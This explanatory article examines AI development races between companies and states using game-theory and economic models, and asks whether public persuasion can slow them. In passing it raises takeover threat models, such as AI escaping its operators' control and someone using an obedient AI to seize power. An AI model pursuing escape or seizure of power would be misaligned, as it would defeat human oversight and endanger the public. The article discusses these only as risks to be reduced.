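# Arms races between AI developers and between nations, and whether public persuasion can reduce them

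## What an AI race is, and how persuasion is supposed to slow it

An artificial intelligence (AI) race is a competition in which companies or states gain from reaching some AI capability before their rivals. Newspapers often call any such competition an "arms race", though that older term properly refers to states competing for military strength.

Races worry people because speed and care draw on the same limited supply of engineers, computing power and time before a launch. The more a company puts into safety effort (making a model safe, or testing it before use), the less it has left for getting there first. Many developers might accept a delay if their rivals delayed too, but few want to be the only one waiting. Governments face a similar choice about regulation. One proposed remedy is to persuade enough voters, officials or executives that the race is dangerous, on the idea that they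 will then press for rules that reduce the incentive to race.

### The competitors and what they want

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, are at the centre of the race. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The developer with the best model hopes to attract the researchers it wants and to win customers, whose payments fund the next model. Leads are short. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a six-week delay can use up a good part of a lead.

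Investors pay for much of this and expect a return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by the political communication scholar Dave Karpf, says the company was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market" (its sales if it won every possible customer), which gives an idea of what buyers were hoping for. Anthropic also told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* on the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches. Lawyers put every conceivable risk into a prospectus, so the line does not show how large the effect is, but the company did acknowledge the trade-off in a document where false statements carry legal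 risk.

The United States government wants economic growth and a military edge, and it measures both against China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), President Donald Trump treats AI leadership as a key part of that rivalry and light regulation as the way to keep it. China's government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its military officers hope commercial AI will help their forces catch up with the strongest militaries. Its leader, Xi Jinping, also courts poorer countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes his offer of open-source AI, which anyone may download and adapt, as an alternative to costly Western systems. A country with this strategy could gain a good deal from having the most widely used models, even if someone else had the most capable one.

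### Three contests under one name

People who talk about "the AI race" usually conflate three contests. Companies compete for customers, states compete for military strength, and both compete to build AI that outperforms people at most work. The industry calls such AI artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence if it far exceeds human ability.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman draw a related distinction between "commercial, national, and human" lenses on AI, and note that these overlap. The same model might bring in subscription revenue, find holes in an enemy's computer networks and help engineers write its successor.

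The contests differ in how much second place is worth. A company that comes second in the contest for customers can still do very well, and its presence benefits the public. Altman and Brockman credit commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Military strength is relative, so one state's gain is its rival's loss, though a weaker state may still be able to deter a stronger one. In the contest for superhuman AI, some people expect the winner to use its system to build a better one, and that one to build the next, until nobody can catch up. If they are right, second place is worth very little, and first place may be worth no more if the winner cannot control what it has built.

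Slowing one contest need not slow the others. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, but it released two new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. The postponement was an example of pacing, the deliberate slowing of growth in capability, and the company kept selling as before. A release delay instead keeps a finished model from customers, while the developer's own researchers may go on using it.

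### Why competitors race when they would rather not

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a few simple models of the problem. The basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is an example, because a driver who switches to the right alone only causes a crash. Everyone driving on the right is an equally good equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be one that everybody dislikes.

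The prisoner's dilemma has a bad equilibrium of this kind. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The table below uses illustrative numbers, with A's result first and B's second in each cell. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

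If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is one point better in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have gotten 3 each by holding back. Better information about the rival's plans does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

A stag hunt differs only in that each side does best to hold back if the other does too. The name comes from a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone.

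| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. A's better choice depends on how much it trusts B. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then gives A an average payoff of 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives it 2 + *p*, so A does better by holding back if *p* is above one half. Reassurance can therefore lead A to hold back by raising *p* above one half, even without a penalty for racing.

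Much of the argument about AI races is over which payoff table applies. Someone who thinks the winner takes an enormous prize and can manage the danger sees a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who sees a large risk of an accident that would harm every competitor, whoever causes it, will put a lower value on winning alone and may see a stag hunt. Economists have built fuller models in which each team also chooses how much safety to give up, but the value of winning alone matters in those too.

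States also face the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then arms in turn. Suppose a country installs AI-guided missile defences around its ports. Its neighbour notices that the defences would also blunt any retaliation, wonders whether an attack is coming, and builds more missiles. The first country takes the new missiles as proof that it was right to worry. Both are now worse off, though neither wanted a war. Limits on technology can have a similar effect. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department told data centre operators in five countries to get a licence before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Washington can regard such a rule as a precaution, but a planner in Beijing could see it as a reason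 to build faster at home.

### Persuasion as a chain of four steps

The case for persuasion rests on a chain of causes, which its supporters seldom write out in full:

1. A message changes what people believe about AI.
2. Their new beliefs alter what they demand of politicians and companies.
3. Those demands produce rules or agreements.
4. The rules change what a competitor gains by racing.

Each step can fail separately. A message may never reach its audience, or the audience may distrust the messenger. Amodei is an awkward messenger for restraint because, as Karpf observes, his company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Karpf accepts that competition for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but still doesn't want Amodei to set the pace.

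People who become worried about AI may still vote on other issues, or may disagree about what to ask for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a slower pace under law and calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The same worry can lead people to support either demand, and the two camps may then spend their effort opposing each other.

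Demands also have to get through a legislature, where they meet organised objections. One is the charge of "regulatory capture", that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made that charge against Amodei's plan in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many firms making small custom models cannot.

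Campaigners most easily overlook the last step, and the prisoner's dilemma table shows what it requires. In the table, racing is worth one point more than restraint, so a guaranteed fine of two points would make restraint the better choice for both sides, whatever each expected of the other. But if inspectors catch only one breach in three, the average fine falls to two thirds of a point and racing is again the better choice. A rule therefore needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. It also has to cover the rivals that matter. An American law can bind every developer in California without much changing the race between the United States and China.

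The whole chain is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each of the four steps had an even chance of working once the previous one had worked, the chain would succeed one time in sixteen. With a four-in-five chance at each step, it would succeed about two times in five. These chances are only illustrative, and real steps can partly succeed, but the calculation is a reason to be careful with evidence about a single step. For example, a poll in which a message shifts opinion is evidence about the first step but not the other three.

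Persuasion may also take a shorter route, either by going straight to a president or chief executive or by working through the labour market. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It would change competitors' incentives without any law, though the evidence is his own recollection. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set this example, which gives others a reason to race too.

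Persuasion can also speed up a race. A message that China is about to pull ahead may lead voters to demand fewer restraints, and if politicians then remove them, racing becomes easier. One speaker can push both ways at once, as Amodei does in his essay when he asks for a slowdown but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A reader who fears China may remember only the second point.

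### The position in late 2026

AI capability was still rising fast in early December 2026. Ya Libnan reports that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Company leaders were publicly asking for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed one within nine hours on 12 September, and Anthropic and OpenAI renewed the call on 30 November. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November he told a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. *‘US opposes globalist regulation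 of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him rejecting "globalist" regulation in the same sentence, but Business Standard gives the word as "robust", which would rule out strong domestic law as well. Congress had passed nothing since the September appeals. The White House and six companies did have a voluntary accord, and their officials met on 3 December to set dates for outside auditors and internal controls. None of the milestones listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) limits how fast a company may train its next model.

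## Why rivals spend less on safety: the economic models

In a prisoner's dilemma each side either races or holds back, but real developers can choose how much to do for safety. They can test a model for three months or three weeks, and give their safety researchers a tenth of the computers or a fiftieth. Economists' fuller models include such choices, so economists can use them to work out how much developers would cut safety and what would make them cut less.

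### A race in which every team can cut corners

Later researchers have often borrowed the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, representing its talent, money and equipment, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

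The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the winner. At *e* = 0 the losing team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

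The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, two teams typically differ in skill by about three points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If μ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most careless team nearly always wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors considered this a reasonable assumption for 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are in the same position, so we can look for a safety level *s* that they would all choose. At that level, each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε.

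1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, however many rivals it has. In each race that it now wins and would have lost, it gets *s* on average where it would have got (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. The expected gain is ε × *es*/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

A team gains by trimming safety as long as *es*/μ is greater than 1/*n*, or equivalently, *s* is greater than μ/(*en*). Teams therefore keep trimming until *s* = μ/(*en*), where the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, teams gain nothing by trimming, even starting from total safety, so the risk is zero.

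With μ = 1, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five such teams settle at 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose total safety, which reduces the risk to 0%.

Teams cut more corners on safety when five compete than when two do, because each has less to lose. Cutting corners can spoil a team's own victory, and a team that wins one time in five has fewer victories to spoil than one that wins half the time. It still gains just as much from each extra cut in safety.

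These safety cuts leave both teams worse off. Two fully hostile teams that both keep to the maximum safety level of 1 would each expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins about 60% of the time and its payoff rises to 0.54. But if both keep cutting until neither can gain by cutting further, each expects a payoff of 0.25.

### Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous

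Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams learn their own capability, or every team's. If two fully hostile teams with μ = 1.5 know neither capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A weak team seldom wins, so it has few victories to lose by taking risks. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the same as it would have chosen without knowing its capability. The better of the two teams has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

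If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up can catch up only by cutting its safety below the leader's by the full size of the lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can therefore choose a safety level of 0.3, because a fully hostile runner-up would have to drop to zero safety just to tie, and a win that is certain to end in disaster is worth nothing to it. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. Two teams are often close together, which leaves the leader little room for safety, so the risk of disaster is about 52%.

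The 0% risk for two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 also depends on their being ignorant. By the same formulas, their risk is 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. Developers in 2026 can buy and test each other's released models, so 42% is probably closer to their situation than 0%. With public knowledge, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67% to 42% but doesn't eliminate it.

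Information about rivals' progress does harm in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, where teams choose only once and can't make a deal, but that isn't enough to show that developers should keep their progress secret. They also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms set their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a full sprint, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep up a slower pace in that game, according to a later paper by the economist Li Gan. A firm that can see its rival's progress can respond if the rival speeds up, instead of having to guess. Information therefore does some good when rivals are trying to keep to a deal.

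### What the results depend on

The 2013 model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. Only one team can win, and the others get nothing except whatever value they place on the winner's success. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so the model excludes precautions that also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. The teams know the exact odds of disaster, and any team can eliminate the risk if it gives up enough speed. There is no regulator and no second round in which teams could punish a cheat.

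Some of these assumptions, such as the single prize, may make the race look worse than it is. Others make it look safer than it is, because a team that underestimates the danger will spend less on safety than the formula predicts, and the runner-up could also cause a disaster.

The teams are also very calculating, but the general result does not seem to depend on that. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) cites work by Han and colleagues in which firms simply learn from one another and still often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them incentives.

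### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

The Armstrong model cannot explain why a company would race if it thought building the technology was a bad bet. In that model, a disaster has a payoff of 0, the lowest possible, so winning never looks worse than a world in which nobody builds anything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) covers this case. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom".

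Splitting the same industry resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, but they race above that size too, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is then negative.

Dziuda gave the reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy. A catastrophe harms a firm whether or not the firm took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, for illustration, that building the AI carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 20. Otherwise the winner gains 10 and the other firms gain nothing. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody built the AI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −8, while one that takes part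 with an even chance of winning expects −5. Taking part is the better choice unless the extra competition raises the chance of catastrophe above 52%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues, in terms of financial options, that waiting does not protect against ruin if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

This may explain why some executives warn about AI while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm might sincerely want rules for the whole industry, because common rules reduce the pressure to keep pace by giving up safety. But a firm that wanted rules only to hamper its competitors would say the same thing in public, and the model provides no way to tell the two apart.

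In this model, one firm can slow the race by credibly committing itself to more safety and a slower pace. Its competitors respond by slowing down as well, and all of them may end up better off. A firm facing a slower rival needs less speed to stay in contention, so it can shift resources from speed to safety. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have little reason to slow down if the company could soon abandon it.

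In this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety in markets with fewer players, because developers then spend some of them on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry, contrary to the view of campaigners who assume that less computing power is always safer.

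### Releasing too early, and waiting for someone else to go first

A developer also has to decide when to release a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release a product now or test it privately and release it later. A firm with the whole market earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe product. A firm that releases an unsafe product makes a liability payment and then withdraws the product. Private testing may miss the fault. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later, because it has already collected user data and its customers find switching inconvenient.

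In the simplest case, the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, and testing always finds the fault. Suppose there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe, liability is also 1, and both periods count equally. Releasing immediately then loses an average of 0.10 in the first period (0.45 − 0.55) and reveals nothing that testing would not, so the firms would earn the most in total if both waited. The table shows each firm's expected earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three sizes of first-mover advantage.

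| Market share the first mover keeps | Both wait | One releases early (leader, follower) | Both release early | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.225 each | 0.170, 0.180 | 0.175 each | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.225 each | 0.215, 0.135 | 0.175 each | Both wait or both release |
| 80% | 0.225 each | 0.260, 0.090 | 0.175 each | Both release |

At 80% this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 70% it is a stag hunt. If both firms in the stag hunt release early, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 60% there is no race. The products are equally dangerous in all three rows, so to tell which row the industry is in, one would need to know how readily customers switch products, not how dangerous AI is.

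A race is more likely in this case when the companies' products are similar. If both companies build on the same methods, their products will tend to be either both safe or both unsafe. A company with a safe product will therefore probably face competition later, which makes a head start worth more.

The opposite failure appears when private testing is less reliable, because each firm then has a reason to let the other release first and learn from what goes wrong. Suppose tests catch only 80% of faults, the first mover keeps 55% of the market, and the shared chance of a fault is 58%. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.130 if both release at once and about 0.106 if both wait. If only one releases, it expects 0.071, while the firm that waits expects 0.189. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases.

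That is slower than would maximize the firms' own profits, though the public may be happy with it. When the harm to society is large, society usually does best in the model if nobody releases early. The law could align a firm's interests with the public's by setting its liability at the total harm divided by one plus the consumers' benefit, with the firm's profit counted as 1. If the harm is 10 and consumers gain as much as the firm does, liability should be 5. Even then, the first-mover advantage could drive two competitors to release too soon. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk may be justified because governments have few ways to shrink that advantage.

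All of this depends on the firm being able to withdraw a bad product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less so for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, or for a system that has escaped its operators' control. Nobody would want a rival to make a mistake in those last two cases, even if they could learn from it.

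### How strong the pressure might be

None of these models estimates how much the race speeds companies up. Gan (2026) tries to do so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three frontier developers, which he calls labs, go through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

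Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines these two effects into the "value of a month", the net amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

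Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it removed at least *r* of hazard, where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, 0.25% a month. A lab acting alone asks for much more:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own part of the danger its speed creates. The second term arises because a month's lead takes winning chances away from rivals. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3% a month. Gan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "racing wedge".

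At the speed labs choose when racing, a lab would refuse a month's delay that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 73%, because the reduction is slightly too small to justify the delay for a single lab, though the labs as a group would readily accept it.

In the main calibration, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

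The evidence for these figures is weak. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research and chose the value of κ that makes them do so, without measuring how strongly labs respond to a lead. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for labs to race that hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threshold for a racing lab would be 1.7% a month. Racing would still be riskier than a common rule, at 25% against about 4%, but the gap would be 21 percentage points rather than 69.

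The share of the gap that comes from competition for the prize, rather than from labs ignoring the danger they impose on others, also depends on which cause is removed first. In the main case, removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap. If labs first take into account the whole danger of their own research, removing the competition afterwards accounts for only 39% of it. Neither figure is the right one, because the two causes multiply each other.

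Gan applies the model to the White House accord and expects its audits alone to leave the race as fast as before, because a lab that passes its audit still gains just as much from arriving early. The audits might even speed up the race. If they pushed every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall from 75% to about 54%, but going faster would offset part of the safety benefit. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to about 4%.

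The conclusion holds for audits that do not affect speed, but not if an auditor could stop training until a lab brought its risk below a legal limit. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes such a regime, in which assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The project guesses that the risk would fall to about 40%. Gan uses that figure as an input to his model, so the model provides no independent evidence that such a cap would work.

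He is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors about a single company's restraint. When one of three labs drops to the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring. A small act of restraint might even lead rivals to speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times as large with three labs and more than eight times with four, so a company hoping to set an example is better off with one serious rival than several.

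### Which parts of the models persuasion could reach

Enmity is the most obvious target for persuasion, because it is partly an attitude. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Persuasion can also increase enmity. If an executive comes to believe that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, or an official comes to believe this about China's success, their enmity has risen to *e* = 1.

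A contract could lower the effective enmity between firms even if they disliked each other as much as before. Bova and colleagues add to the model a promise by every competitor to give away a share of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and the firms regard those donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. For two teams with μ = 1 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster drops from 67% to 49%. The firms still have to believe that a winner with that much money and power would keep its promise.

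Competitors' beliefs about the size of the prize also matter a great deal. In Gan's model, halving the prize share alone cuts the computing power that racing labs devote to research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk from 75% to 49%. Convincing investors that customers will switch freely between AI systems might have some of this effect, since an early lead would then be worth less. However, campaigners usually tell people that AI will be immensely powerful, which may frighten the public but could also persuade investors to spend more on finishing first.

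Public opinion could change the number of competitors only through policy, such as licensing or merger approval. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53% in the same model. But in the 2013 model, extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Concentrating the industry also gives more power to the remaining labs, a drawback that none of these models includes.

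Persuasion might change developers' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is, and whose losses they care about. If the labs in Gan's model put the risk of full-speed development below about 12%, they would devote more than half their computing power to research even with no prize to win. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those surveys did not ask about his scenario. Convincing developers that the risk is higher would remove that reason for speed, but his labs still race when they know it is 75%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a disaster costs firms only their own future profits, and notes that they could sustain a slower pace more easily if they also counted any of society's losses. An executive who counted those losses might slow down even if the market did not change.

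Public campaigns cannot change how much speed a developer gains by skipping a precaution, because that depends mostly on the technology. The only remedy Armstrong and his co-authors could suggest was to steer research towards methods where recklessness brings little advantage. Campaigns also cannot determine how quickly safety researchers learn. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time a slowdown gave them, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model even labs bound by a common rule would not slow down.

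## Whether a shared danger is enough to stop a race

In Gan's model, developers race even though they know the danger. A government might be more cautious if it believed that AI could kill all its people, since its first job is to keep them alive. Whether it would stop depends on whether it thinks it is in a stag hunt, where reassurance about a rival can end a race, or a prisoner's dilemma, where it can't. A warning about disaster might slow a race by lowering the payoffs from racing until the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, but game theorists disagree about whether this would happen.

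### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote these lines in order to argue against them, but first they set out the reasoning behind them. It rests on four assumptions:

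1. Developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon.
2. The country that controls it first can dominate all others, because AI workers would speed up its economy and its weapons research.
3. Every other country's security depends on who gets that power.
4. Some rival is already racing, or soon will be.

People with this view most fear that a dictatorship will win the race and then rule permanently, without free elections or any escape from surveillance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

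Many supporters of racing agree that AI might escape human control, but they don't think this is a reason to slow down. Safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and may soon need them as assistants, so slowing AI could also slow safety research. If AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Delay also postpones the medical and economic benefits. On this view, a state with a determined rival can only choose between building a dangerous AI itself and letting its rival build an equally dangerous one.

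### Counting the risks of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and then revise them three times. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of two states.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Risks of racing counted | Doubts about domination added | Gains from cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
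| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Loss of control is only one of the dangers. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop the leader. Rapid upheavals could pile up until institutions collapse, and people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. Research on making AI obedient does not remove these other dangers, and racing makes that research less useful. A test for dangerous abilities does little good if the race keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds an older worry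 about arms races, that the country that starts one may lose it.

With the danger included, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does one point better by racing than by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. The danger makes the race worse for both states but gives neither a reason to stop.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A country slightly behind might still defend itself, and it could steal the leading model or train its own on that model's answers. If AI did improve itself very quickly, the leader could lose control of it, and no country would win. A state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

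Only the third revision produces a stag hunt. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperating states could share safety research, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice if *p* is above one third.

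That figure is unreliable because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same but *p* would have to be above two thirds. The 5 also includes the benefits of agreements that nobody has yet negotiated, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely such agreements are. A supporter of racing could accept everything they write about the danger and still reject the last column.

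The table also makes the case for racing look stronger by ranking a mutual race, which might kill everyone, above being the only state to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction may be far worse than a rival's domination, but set the point aside. If a mutual race were worth −1, a state with the payoffs in the last column would hold back whatever its rival did. A state with those in the second column would be in a game of chicken, where each side races only if it expects the other to hold back. Whether a state races therefore depends a good deal on whether its government thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction.

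### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, presents a bleaker model, in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a state races, even if the state knows exactly how bad it would be.

Suppose two states are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs the first mover 10. There is an 80% chance that the AI is safe, in which case the first mover gets a prize worth 100 and the other state gets nothing. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 500. A state can work out its choice in three steps:

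1. If it deploys first, it expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
2. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −0.2 × 500 = −100.
3. Deploying first is therefore better by 70, which is just 0.8 × 100 − 10. The expected loss from the catastrophe, 0.2 × 500, is the same in both cases, so it disappears when the state subtracts one from the other.

If the catastrophe cost 5,000 instead of 500, the state would expect −930 from deploying and −1,000 from waiting, and the difference would still be 70. In general, with a prize *V*, a chance π that the AI is safe, a catastrophe cost *D* and a deployment cost *I*, the two payoffs are

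π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the first mover, and −(1 − π)*D* for the other state.

The difference is π*V* − *I*, which does not contain *D*.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5, where going first starts to beat going second, to 137.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 5,000, the lower end stays the same and the upper end rises to 1,262.5.

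Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. War starts only if a state decides to strike, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike.

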